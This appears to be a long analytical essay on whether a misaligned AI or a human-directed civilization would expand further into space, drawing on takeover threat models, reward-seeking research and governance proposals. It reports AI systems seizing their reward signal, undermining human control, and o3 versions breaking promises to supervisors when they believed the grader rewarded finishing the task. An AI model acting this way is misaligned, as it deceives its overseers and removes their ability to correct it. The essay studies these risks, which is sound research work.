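A small penalty for using resources can sharply limit expansion. The remaining doubt is one in a million, so removing all of it is worth at most a millionth of the value of success. If the goal also subtracts a billionth of that value for each star used, the AI can never gain by using more than 1,000 stars. Some doubts also might not shrink with more resources. An AI that suspects its sensors are giving false readings doesn't necessarily learn more by adding sensors.

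Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that an AI's goals would all be possible to satisfy fully. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares an AI with a person who needs only so much oxygen but would always like to improve the world a little more. Similarly, an AI with many goals would have a use for the rest of the universe if just one of them were open-ended. If an AI had 20 goals and each independently had a 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one being open-ended would be 88%.

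But an AI with many goals is also more likely to have at least one that counts against expansion. A person who wants more wealth may also dislike cutting down forests, and what they do depends on which preference is stronger. The argument from mixed goals therefore works best when the AI's other goals are unaffected by what happens in space.

Developers might instead try to build an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough. Tomasik discusses an AI that searches until it finds a plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom points out that the first such plan might happen to use the resources of the cosmos. Tomasik replies that the search could start with simple plans or penalize cosmic ones, and concludes that such an AI might kill all humans without ever spreading to the stars. That outcome would be close to the empty future, apart from whatever the AI did on Earth.

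Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement is more pessimistic about AIs limiting their effort. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way for an AI to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that companies have little commercial reason to build lazy AIs. The claim about stability is a judgement based on past research, not a proof, and experiments on current systems can test part of it.

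AIs with modest goals may also be less likely to take over in the first place. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score on a task, as long as nobody catches them undermining human control. An AI that wanted nothing else would gain little from rebelling. Redwood Research warns that this may stop working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

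If AIs whose goals need few resources rebel less often, the AIs that take power will tend to be more ambitious than misaligned AIs in general. Suppose half of misaligned AIs have such modest goals and half have open-ended ones, and that those with modest goals are a tenth as likely to seize power. Then AIs with open-ended goals would carry out 10 of every 11 takeovers. The comparison with a human-directed civilization concerns only AIs that have already taken power, so it should give ambitious AIs more weight than their share of all misaligned AIs.

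### Expansion for protection

An AI that has everything it wants might still expand to avoid losing it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an AI wants only to paint one car red, and it builds defences around the car so that nobody can ever paint it blue. Such an AI might also gather matter from other galaxies to guard against aliens who could arrive millions of years later. Even if the chance of an attack were tiny, the AI might send a probe because doing so would take very few resources.

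An AI that cares about safety also has reasons to limit its expansion. Every distant colony is a powerful machine that could malfunction or change its goals, and news of the problem would take years or longer to arrive, even at light speed. Bostrom notes that a single ruling AI might avoid technologies that could threaten its internal stability. Self-replicating probes could be one such technology. An AI would therefore expand if it feared aliens more than its own copies, but otherwise might keep only the nearest stars.

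The argument that a misaligned AI would expand to defend itself is much stronger if the AI can copy its goals reliably. Omohundro expects AIs to work hard at preserving their goals, and an AI able to seize Earth would probably have made progress on this already. But an AI doesn't have to occupy every star to protect the ones it uses. It might post machines around its territory, which would let it control a large region while using little of it.

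### Goals about one place

Bostrom argues that an AI that cares only about its home planet would still have reasons to take distant resources. It could use them to strengthen the planet's defences or to build computers that work out how best to arrange it. The benefit of each new star might fall steeply, but it would stay above zero while the effort needed to acquire one kept falling.

Olson found a distance at which the benefit does reach zero. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, starts from the event horizon, at 16.6 billion light-years, and treats this distance as a budget. A frontier that moves at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up *R/v* of the budget to reach a galaxy at distance *R*, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each signal between that galaxy and home then uses up another *R*. The most distant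 colony that can exchange *n* signals with home therefore satisfies

R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years.

With no signals (*n* = 0), this gives the distance to the farthest galaxy that the frontier can reach. With one signal (*n* = 1), it gives the distance to the farthest colony that can ever send a signal home. The cube of the ratio of the second distance to the first, 1/(1 + v)³, is the share of the final volume that can send at least one signal home.

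| Speed of the frontier | Farthest colony (billion light-years) | Farthest colony that can signal home (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can never signal home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of c | 3.3 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 50% of c | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 80% of c | 13.3 | 7.4 | 83% |
| Almost c | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5% |

At expansion speeds above about 26% of light speed, most of the volume eventually reached is permanently out of contact with home. A computer there could solve a problem about the home planet but could never send back the answer. A fortress there would be useless for defending home, because by the time it was built, an invader setting out from the area could no longer reach home.

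An AI that cares only about its home galaxy would therefore have no reason to go beyond this distance, and even a slight disadvantage would be enough to stop it. It might well stop sooner, because an answer from a colony near the limit would take many billions of years to arrive, long after most local questions had been settled. Even from the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, some 230 million light-years away, Olson calculates that there is time for only about 70 signals. If the AI wanted matter shipped home at the speed of its frontier, it could use only matter from within half the maximum distance, which is one-eighth of the volume.

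Even within this limit, such an AI travelling at 80% of light speed could reach hundreds of millions of galaxies from which signals could still return home.

If every settlement values its own neighbourhood, expansion continues to the physical limit. A colony at the edge of contact may be useless to the original AI, but the colony may find the next galaxy useful because it is nearby. Olson notes that goals can even change along the way, as long as each new settlement sees some value in the next step. An AI that wanted to stop at the edge of contact would have to build colonies that kept caring about a distant home for billions of years.

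### Impatient AIs

An AI might discount the future, valuing a paperclip today more than one next year. Bostrom concludes that discounting at a constant rate would not by itself make an AI stop expanding. The benefits of a probe launched in 100 million years count for almost nothing today, but so do the resources used to launch it. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so a probe worth launching now is still worth launching then.

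The delay between launch and arrival is a different matter. If a probe costs C and brings resources worth R after a delay of *d* years, launching it is worthwhile only if

R × e^(−rd) > C,

where *r* is the discount rate. At 1% a year, the Sun's whole future output is worth about 100 years of its present output, or 1.2 × 10³⁶ joules. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Counting only that cost, the AI would send a probe to a star like the Sun if the resources arrived within about 3,500 years. This is plenty of time to hop between neighbouring stars, so the AI could gradually fill most of the Milky Way.

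An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year would not travel to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. At that rate, even the value of all Andromeda's stars would justify a delay of only about 6,000 years, and the galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the trip would take at least 2.5 million years. The rate would have to be roughly 0.002% a year or lower for the trip to be worthwhile. Mild impatience could therefore limit an AI to about one galaxy, while a patient AI with the same technology could settle hundreds of millions.

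A fixed deadline would limit expansion even more. An AI that cared only about the next century could not use anything more than 100 light-years away, and it would have little reason to start projects that would produce results only near the end. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to achieve among the features that might discourage an AI from making large investments.

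### Control of the reward signal

Developers often train AIs with a reward signal, a number that is higher when the AI does better. A sufficiently capable AI might seize control of the signal and set it as high as possible. Omohundro compares this to rats that refused food and kept pressing a button that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through wires. A chess robot could similarly change the number in its internal register of games won, but this would achieve its goal only if the goal is to raise that number rather than to win actual games.

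The simplest AI of this kind would have no reason to leave Earth, because its reward would already be at the maximum. Tomasik doubts that this would be true of a more sophisticated one. It might expand to guard against aliens, to check its basic beliefs about the world, or to find out whether it could change physics to fit in more reward before the stars die out.

How far a misaligned AI expanded would depend on the duration and quantity its goal required. An AI whose goal was a score of 1 on its current task could stop as soon as it had the score. An AI whose goal was to keep the score at 1 for as long as possible would need energy and protection, and might store the fuel of many galaxies. If the score had no upper limit, more memory would let the AI store more digits, so it could fill everything within reach with computers.

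### Minimizing goals

Some AIs might try to minimize something. Tomasik gives the example of an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer, which might kill every animal on Earth and then search other planets for life that could develop the disease. Tomasik argues that even an AI built to destroy humanity would want cosmic supercomputers to verify that it had succeeded, unless its makers specifically ruled this out.

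An AI that aims to minimize something might still expand widely. If that thing could exist anywhere, the AI would have a reason to visit every reachable galaxy. It could stop much sooner if the thing existed only on Earth, though it might still search further to make sure. An AI that aimed to minimize its own energy use would have the clearest reason not to expand at all.

Minimizers' behavior after they arrive may matter more than how far they go. A minimizer that had wiped out all possible sources of cancer in a galaxy would need only enough machinery to stop them from returning. Tomasik guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers, but if an attempt to control AI fails, he would much rather it result in a minimizer than a maximizer. Real AIs may well have goals of both kinds.

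### Several AIs in rivalry

If several misaligned AIs share power, an AI with modest goals may have to expand to keep its rivals from surrounding it. Omohundro's first-mover advantage then matters more, because whoever reaches a star second may get nothing. It also takes only one ambitious AI to start this process. If five AIs each had an independent 50% chance of wanting to expand, the chance that at least one did would be 97%. Olson (2015) similarly argues that the few civilizations that choose to expand will end up with essentially all the resources.

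Rivalry could also prevent expansion. AIs might destroy one another before any left the solar system, or make a binding agreement to leave some regions alone. Bostrom accepts that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. The argument needs fewer assumptions for an AI without rivals.

Rivals would also have to predict one another's moves. This takes computation that an AI without rivals wouldn't need, and some of it might involve detailed models of other minds. Two groups of AIs that captured the same number of stars could therefore run very different amounts of computation, depending on how well the AIs within each group got along.

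### Inert products and continual computation

A misaligned AI could capture more stars than a human-directed civilization but use them for less computation. Tomasik notes that a paperclip, once made, is inert and may last a long time before it needs replacing. Human values tend to require continuous computation. A simulated person, for example, has to keep running to go on enjoying life.

Making the paperclips might not take much thought either. An AI would need adaptable machines to set up factories on planets with different conditions. Once the factories were running, simple machines could repeat the same steps under a few intelligent supervisors. Tomasik expects the AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and strategy, but thinks most of its other activity might be fairly mechanical.

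Suppose a misaligned AI kept one Earth mass of computers for every solar mass of material it captured. About three millionths of that material would then be used for computing. If the AI captured all 4.13 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest case, it would run as much computation as a civilization that used about 12,000 galaxies entirely for computing. A human-directed civilization that stopped 326 million light-years from Earth would hold tens of thousands of galaxies, so it could run more computation than the AI, whose territory would be about 70,000 times as large.

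But paperclips are only a stock example, and Tomasik expects some misaligned AIs to have goals that require constant computation. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would use nearly all its resources for computing. So would one that used its galaxies to check whether it had achieved its goal, or to plan improvements to its home planet. An AI whose developers had narrowly failed to give it human values might also simulate enormous numbers of lives.

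An AI that wanted only inert products could still run computations while making them. Stars are mostly hydrogen, and an AI that wanted steel paperclips would have to fuse it into iron. This would release about 0.9% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, more than ten times the fraction of its mass that the Sun will radiate in its lifetime. The AI could use that energy for computing without making fewer paperclips, and could turn the computers into paperclips afterwards. Whether it used the energy this way would depend on whether it still had anything useful to work out.

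## Experiments on how current AI systems treat limited goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that does a little and then stops is harder to build than one that keeps going. Researchers can test a small part of this claim by giving language models a goal with a clear upper limit and checking whether they stop there. A model might overshoot because it has a goal that goes beyond its instructions, or because it loses track of the task. Only the first would be a reason to expect expansion into space, so why a model overshoots matters as well as how often it does.

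### Holding a quantity at a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text simulations. One simulation is based on the way bodies keep their internal conditions stable. The model manages a single number that has a target value. At each step the number changes at random by between −5 and +3, and the model chooses how much to add. It earns one point per unit added. If the number is more than ten away from the target, the model gets a penalty of ten points for every unit of the difference. The simulation reports points and penalties to the model separately. In ten runs of 100 steps each, both models mostly kept the number close to its target.

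The models did much worse with two such numbers, even though the numbers had no effect on each other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first number within about ten of its target but added more and more to the second. It added 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25 and 30, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. The second number finished 10,978 above its target of 100. In another run, the model did well for about 40 steps, but then the second number began to climb and finished 227 above its target.

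It is hard to say what the model was maximizing, although its behavior looks like that of a runaway maximizer. At step 99, it earned 325 points for the units it added and received a penalty of almost 110,000. An AI maximizing its total score would have stopped adding units long before then. If the model had been maximizing only the number of units added, it could have entered a million at the first step, because the rules set no upper limit.

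The steady rise of five units at a time suggests a simpler explanation, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose call self-imitation. A language model predicts how a text continues, and a long record of rising numbers makes another rise likely. Similar repetition appeared without any runaway behavior in a simulation where GPT-4o mini had to harvest a renewable resource. In one run, it harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation until the end, while the stock grew to its maximum of 20 units. Once the stock was full, it could have harvested 5 units at every step without reducing it, according to the simulation's growth formula. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead harvested too much.

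Another proposed explanation, which would matter more for expansion, is that developers may train models on a plain sum of the scores for different objectives. The best way to raise such a sum is often to put everything into one objective. In a further simulation, the models divided up to ten units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten into the first objective from step 11 onwards. The last ten units earned it less than one point but would have earned more than six in the neglected objective, and the imbalance brought a penalty of 460 points at that step alone. Performance improved when the instructions mentioned the need for balance, but the failures still occurred.

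An AI that learned to value every unit of resources equally would value its billionth galaxy as much as its first. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with rewards that grow more slowly as the total rises, or that fall once a quantity passes its target. Only the second kind would give an AI a reason to stop, because the first still rewards gaining more. With a logarithmic reward, for example, going from 400 million galaxies to 4 billion is worth as much as going from one to ten.

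The study is weak evidence about how common such failures are. Both models are small and date from 2024. The researchers identified failures by reading the logs and did not publish failure rates. An AI able to seize Earth would have to keep track of its plans for far more than 100 steps, so if the models overshot because they were copying their own earlier actions, such an AI would probably no longer have that problem.

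### Consistent preferences

Omohundro's argument for expansion assumes an AI whose choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have such a ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

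One test was how often a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ(x), so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two values into a probability. The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices.

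These results support the idea that more capable AIs have more consistent preferences, but a consistent AI need not have open-ended goals. It could consistently prefer to leave galaxies untouched. Even an AI that always preferred more galaxies might value the extra ones very little. A ranking alone wouldn't reveal this, but choices between gambles could. If an AI has no preference between ten galaxies for certain and a 50% chance of twenty, with nothing otherwise, it values the second ten as much as the first. If it would rather have the ten for certain than a 99% chance of a million, with nothing otherwise, then ten galaxies already give it at least 99% of the value of a million.

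The study also relied on models' stated preferences. A model that answers consistently about one-sentence scenarios may not act on the same preferences when it has tools and a task.

### Seeking reward instead of the intended goal

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking.

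Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) gives the example of a game-playing AI that spun its boat in circles because this scored points. The AI was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that solves a problem honestly only because it expects the grader to punish cheating is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

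Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the developers want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research avoided this problem by changing what models believed (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader liked one style of code and the developers another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy wrote code in the style it thought the grader liked, the copies were reward-seeking.

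The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed much less over the run.

They also tested the earliest and latest versions on a task the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, while the other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

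| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Models that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader's preference more than the original models did. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

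Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, nearly all of which involved coding. The increase during o3's training was smaller and less certain on two of their four main coding tests. They checked whether later versions remembered the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend. But the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

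### Why training might produce reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards, as long as it tends to appear alongside something that is rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄,

where z̄ is the average level of the trait, w is how many copies each individual leaves and w̄ is the average of w. In training, high-scoring answers "leave more copies" because the model becomes more likely to give them. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and training makes long answers twice as common relative to short ones. The covariance is 0.25 and w̄ is 1.5, so the share of long answers rises by a sixth, from one half to two thirds. The result is the same whether length earned the reward or merely accompanied better content.

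In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden quality. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with that quality and less common when it correlated negatively, closely following the equation. If no answer displayed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

Training could reinforce a tendency to gather more than a task requires in the same way, if models that collected spare money or computing power also finished more tasks. It could also reinforce stopping when the work is done, if graders penalized waste. But training cannot directly reward or punish settling a galaxy, because no model can do that during training. An AI's goals for space would depend on how it extended habits learned on much smaller tasks.

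*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. Working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, while a skill specific to one task has to be learned separately. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, if the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training setups.

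### How far a reward-seeking AI would expand

If reward-seeking persisted in a far more capable AI, how far it expanded would depend on which reward it cared about and for how long. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, its present attempt at a task. An AI that cared about nothing else would have no use for other stars. Even if the episode lasted a year, the AI would not have time to dismantle Mercury, and nothing it sent to the nearest star, over four light-years away, would arrive in time to affect the score.

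After a takeover, it might be unclear when the episode ended. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker might, in the extreme case, try to seize the reward process. If no developer remained to end the episode, the AI might stop once it had the highest possible score, or it might keep gathering fuel to maintain that score. If there were no grader, the approval it had been seeking would be undefined, and the experiments don't show what it would seek instead.

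Some AIs might seek reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their expansion into space would depend on that underlying goal. The o3 experiments cannot distinguish these AIs from ones that want reward for its own sake, because both kinds follow the grader while it has power over them.

Redwood Research also warns that reward-seeking is only one of several similar motives, which carry different risks. For example, an AI that wanted to remain in use for as long as possible would have reason to think far beyond the current episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses how motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations could lead to human disempowerment, and calls its analysis "inherently speculative". If taking power requires plans that last longer than one episode, reward-seekers with longer horizons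 are the most likely to succeed, and they also have more reason to expand.

### From simulated tasks to distant galaxies

A short simulated task can test whether a model overshoots a target, but it is very weak evidence about what a system with decisive power would do with distant galaxies. In the BioBlue simulations, a model could exceed the target just by typing a larger number. Settling a galaxy would require designing probes and carrying out a plan over millions of years, which an AI that overshot only by mistake would be unlikely to do.

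Stopping at the target is not strong evidence of a limited goal either. The model's instructions specify the target, and an AI with open-ended goals of its own could still follow them while working for someone else. Its behavior would be evidence about those goals only when it had spare resources and some freedom to choose how to use them.

A better test would give capable models a finite job lasting several weeks, along with access to far more money and computing power than they needed. Researchers could record what the models acquired after finishing the job, and whether more capable models acquired more or less. A clear trend would be useful evidence about whether AIs tend to develop open-ended goals. But the models in the test would be under human supervision, and an AI that had taken over might behave differently without it.

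## Proposals and surveys on how far a human-directed civilization would expand

A human-directed civilization has no single goal, so how far it expands depends on what its members want and which of them can overrule the others. If ten billion biological humans could live around each star, as Bostrom assumes, the hundred billion people in Forethought's "Common-sense utopia" would need only about ten stars. Anyone who expects such a civilization to take billions of galaxies has to explain what its members would want that ten stars could not provide.

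### Reasons to take everything

Total utilitarianism gives one reason to want unlimited expansion. On this view, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it, so the billionth galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. A government acting on this view would keep expanding until it reached physical limits.

Self-interest could have the same effect. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* points out that people may never have enough years of life, even though they soon have enough mansions. Once medicine has removed the usual causes of death, a person's lifespan depends on how much energy they have to keep their mind running, and a thousand galaxies can power it for about a thousand times as long as one. Someone who wants to live as long as possible can therefore always use more resources, as can an AI that wants to make paperclips.

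Steady growth also uses up any fixed territory. If a civilization uses the whole output of one star and its needs grow by 1% a year, it will need 10²¹ stars, Ord's lower figure for the affectable universe, in just under 5,000 years. No probe could reach that many stars so quickly, so the civilization would be expanding at its top speed long before then.

Rivalry gives people a reason to expand even if they are content with what they have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a country with an early lead in space to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. The rest of the Solar System has far more energy and material than Earth, so a country that took them first could come to dominate the others without fighting. *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future* describes a scenario in which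 a country slowly and stealthily expands its existing mines and factories in space until nobody can catch up.

This rivalry is over one star, but the winner would own the equipment for reaching other stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that defenders of a star system may have the advantage over attackers. If so, the first to arrive could keep the system indefinitely, which would give all the rivals a reason to hurry.

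Profit is a poor motive for going further. According to Olson's *Capturing the cosmos*, investors in an intergalactic probe would wait at least five million years for even a snapshot from the nearest large galaxy. Olson expects the probes to be launched by people who find meaning in a cosmic mission, probably in small, secretive groups that resemble cults. A group might promise its backers that the probes will rebuild copies of them as rulers of distant worlds. This is speculation about human motives, but it describes people who would launch probes without any practical need for more resources.

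### Reasons to stop earlier

One reason to limit expansion is to protect life that might arise elsewhere. In a fictional scenario on the website of What We Owe the Future, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, humanity debates how to use space before settling it. People agree to leave alone any galaxy with at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life naturally. This protects a third of the galaxies within reach, and twelve billion people divide the other two thirds equally. On Ord's count of 20 billion affectable galaxies, each person would get slightly more than one.

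A, majority content with what it has would keep expansion small only if it also objected to other people's expansion and had the power to prevent it. People who have all they need may see no point in settling Andromeda, but their indifference wouldn't stop others who want to, and launching probes would take a tiny part of an advanced civilization's resources.

Fear of war is one possible reason to oppose space expansion. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler live in fear of one another and end up fighting. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses an article in which Émile Torres draws on the study of war and international relations to apply a similar idea to space. Torres considers a catastrophic conflict between settlements likely enough to justify extreme caution, and concludes of colonization that "the longer the delay, the better". Unlike a proposal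 to wait until people have made better plans, this advice has no end date.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that strategists should consider suffering risks but calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed. It warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

Part of the disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some reasons to think defenders would. Attacking across great distances takes a lot of resources, distant settlements have less to fight over, and a cloud of dust around a star system could destroy anything arriving at close to light speed. If defenders do have the advantage, the wars Torres describes become less likely, but it would also be impossible for outsiders to force their way in to stop a regime that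 tortured its inhabitants.

*The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* argues that almost every past society made serious moral errors, including slavery and the oppression of women, and that ours is probably making some too. A civilization that expanded now could irreversibly spread its errors across space. Someone persuaded by this argument would delay expansion until people understood their errors better.

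### Proposals to delay settlement

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) contains the most detailed proposals for delaying space expansion. It suggests that governments could ban the ownership of some kinds or quantities of space resources, or require approval from several countries before anyone uses them. The rules could take effect later, once AI starts to improve itself explosively or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

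Forethought also suggests that new space laws include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or limiting it to verified scientific missions. Few people would oppose such a clause today, because few expect anyone to attempt the journey soon. The main existing agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, is unclear about which private uses of space resources it forbids, and US policy on private extraction is very permissive. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends either establishing that the treaty outlaws resource grabs or designing a replacement before the present arrangement breaks down.

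Forethought thinks the world will probably not choose to delay settlement. In that case, it expects "seizers keepers" in practice, meaning that whoever takes a resource first keeps it. Leaders may have only a few years between realizing that large-scale settlement is coming and its start. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours is also doubtful about delay, because serious delay may require more international agreement than companies and rival armed forces would accept. It recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons.

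Even a successful delay of this kind would barely change the final scale. Forethought wants major new laws to expire unless legislators renew them, for example every 20 years, because today's leaders don't know enough to bind their successors. If a ban on leaving the Solar System came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 99.9% chance of surviving each time, it would last about 20,000 years on average. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a delay that long would put 60,000 galaxies out of reach, or 0.0003% of the total.

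A delay could change how minds are treated in the remaining 99.9997%. If people used the time to agree to prohibit torture, or to learn which computations can suffer, the benefit would apply wherever they later settled. A suffering-focused person could therefore have strong reasons to support a 20-year ban, though not because it would keep the civilization small.

### Dividing the galaxies in "AI 2040: Plan A"

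*AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes what they think governments should do about AI. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, a decade later than it would otherwise have arrived. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the plan leads to expansion into space. Once people are confident that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligent AIs then work with those governments to plan the expansion. Alexander adds that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of their safety, people should give them that long.

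The authors moved the division of galaxies from the main scenario to an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. People receive claims to space resources and can sell them, so the rich end up with more galaxies. Another 10% of resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, and a slower schedule that hands out 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.

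If each wait on that schedule were ten times as long as the one before, the ninth share would come after a billion years and the tenth after ten billion. By then many of the galaxies would be unreachable, unless somebody had already sent machines to hold them. A schedule designed for fairness could therefore either reduce the final scale of expansion or require galaxies to be settled before anyone owned them.

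*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to letting people sell their shares. When Russia privatized its state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed, citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within a decade. The essay proposes shares that nobody can sell, lease or borrow against. It would also allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first, then assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years through a later contest or civic process. Reaching the edge of the affectable universe would take over 16 million rounds.

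Letting owners sell their galaxies would probably increase expansion, because people with no plans for a galaxy could sell it to people who had some. If nobody could sell and a third of owners preferred to leave their galaxies untouched, a third of the galaxies would stay that way. According to the essay, few would probably remain idle, since an owner could at least have the material mined and sent home. That would be impossible for the most distant galaxies, because anything sent back would never arrive.

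In the discussion of the *AI 2040* announcement, one reader doubted that many people could sell their claims, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy so many, and worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics. Another replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than fighting over whose values should win. But a general ban on torture would not stop a believer from instructing an AI to keep a whole community faithful forever.

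The ban would reduce suffering only if someone could define torture well enough to enforce the ban in a computer. The supplement acknowledges that such a definition may require considerable thought by advanced AIs. One author expects AIs to be able to solve nearly all such philosophical problems, but concedes that making them capable enough may be very difficult.

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. If it is right, whoever controls the most capable AIs would decide what happens to the galaxies, regardless of the certificates. Most published arguments about the plan concern who would own the galaxies, and very few favour leaving them alone.

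### Whether restraint could last

Permanent restraint would require everyone's cooperation for as long as launching is possible, because a single launch is enough to start expansion. Olson imagines that people who oppose expansion persuade the whole world for 1,000 years, and then their view briefly falls out of favour and someone releases one self-replicating probe. The outcome for the cosmos is almost the same as if the restraint had never existed.

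Only a delay approaching a billion years would put a large share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, the chance of a successful launch in any given year would have to stay below about one in 1.4 billion. Human treaties have been far less durable. Alexander points out that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, with the last one expiring in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's inspectors expect to find 98.5% of the world's AI chips. That might be enough to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI quickly, but a ban on launches fails if inspectors miss one working probe.

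The case for lasting restraint depends on enforcement methods that do not yet exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how two countries could build AIs that would enforce a treaty on both of them, even if both later regretted it. A government could also store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies, so that their values never drifted. This would prevent the changes of mind that make Olson's thousand-year consensus fail. If one authority ruled the world this way, without rivals, its constitution might last an extremely long time.

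The enforcers would also have some physical advantages. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes takes more energy than humanity now uses in a year, and a launcher that powerful would be hard to hide. A slower probe to a nearby star would need much less, though, and its descendants could build the large launchers there. The enforcers might still be able to catch a probe that escaped. If it left at half the speed of light and they sent one after it at 99% of light speed 1,000 years later, theirs would overtake it about 1,000 light-years from Earth. They would still have to remove any colonies it had founded on the way, which would be difficult if defenders have the advantage.

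Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a permanent enforcer for a civilization that does expand. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", strong enough to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, or building weapons that could destroy the universe, if such weapons are possible. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. News of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy, so the enforcer has to be there already because punishment from far away would come too late.

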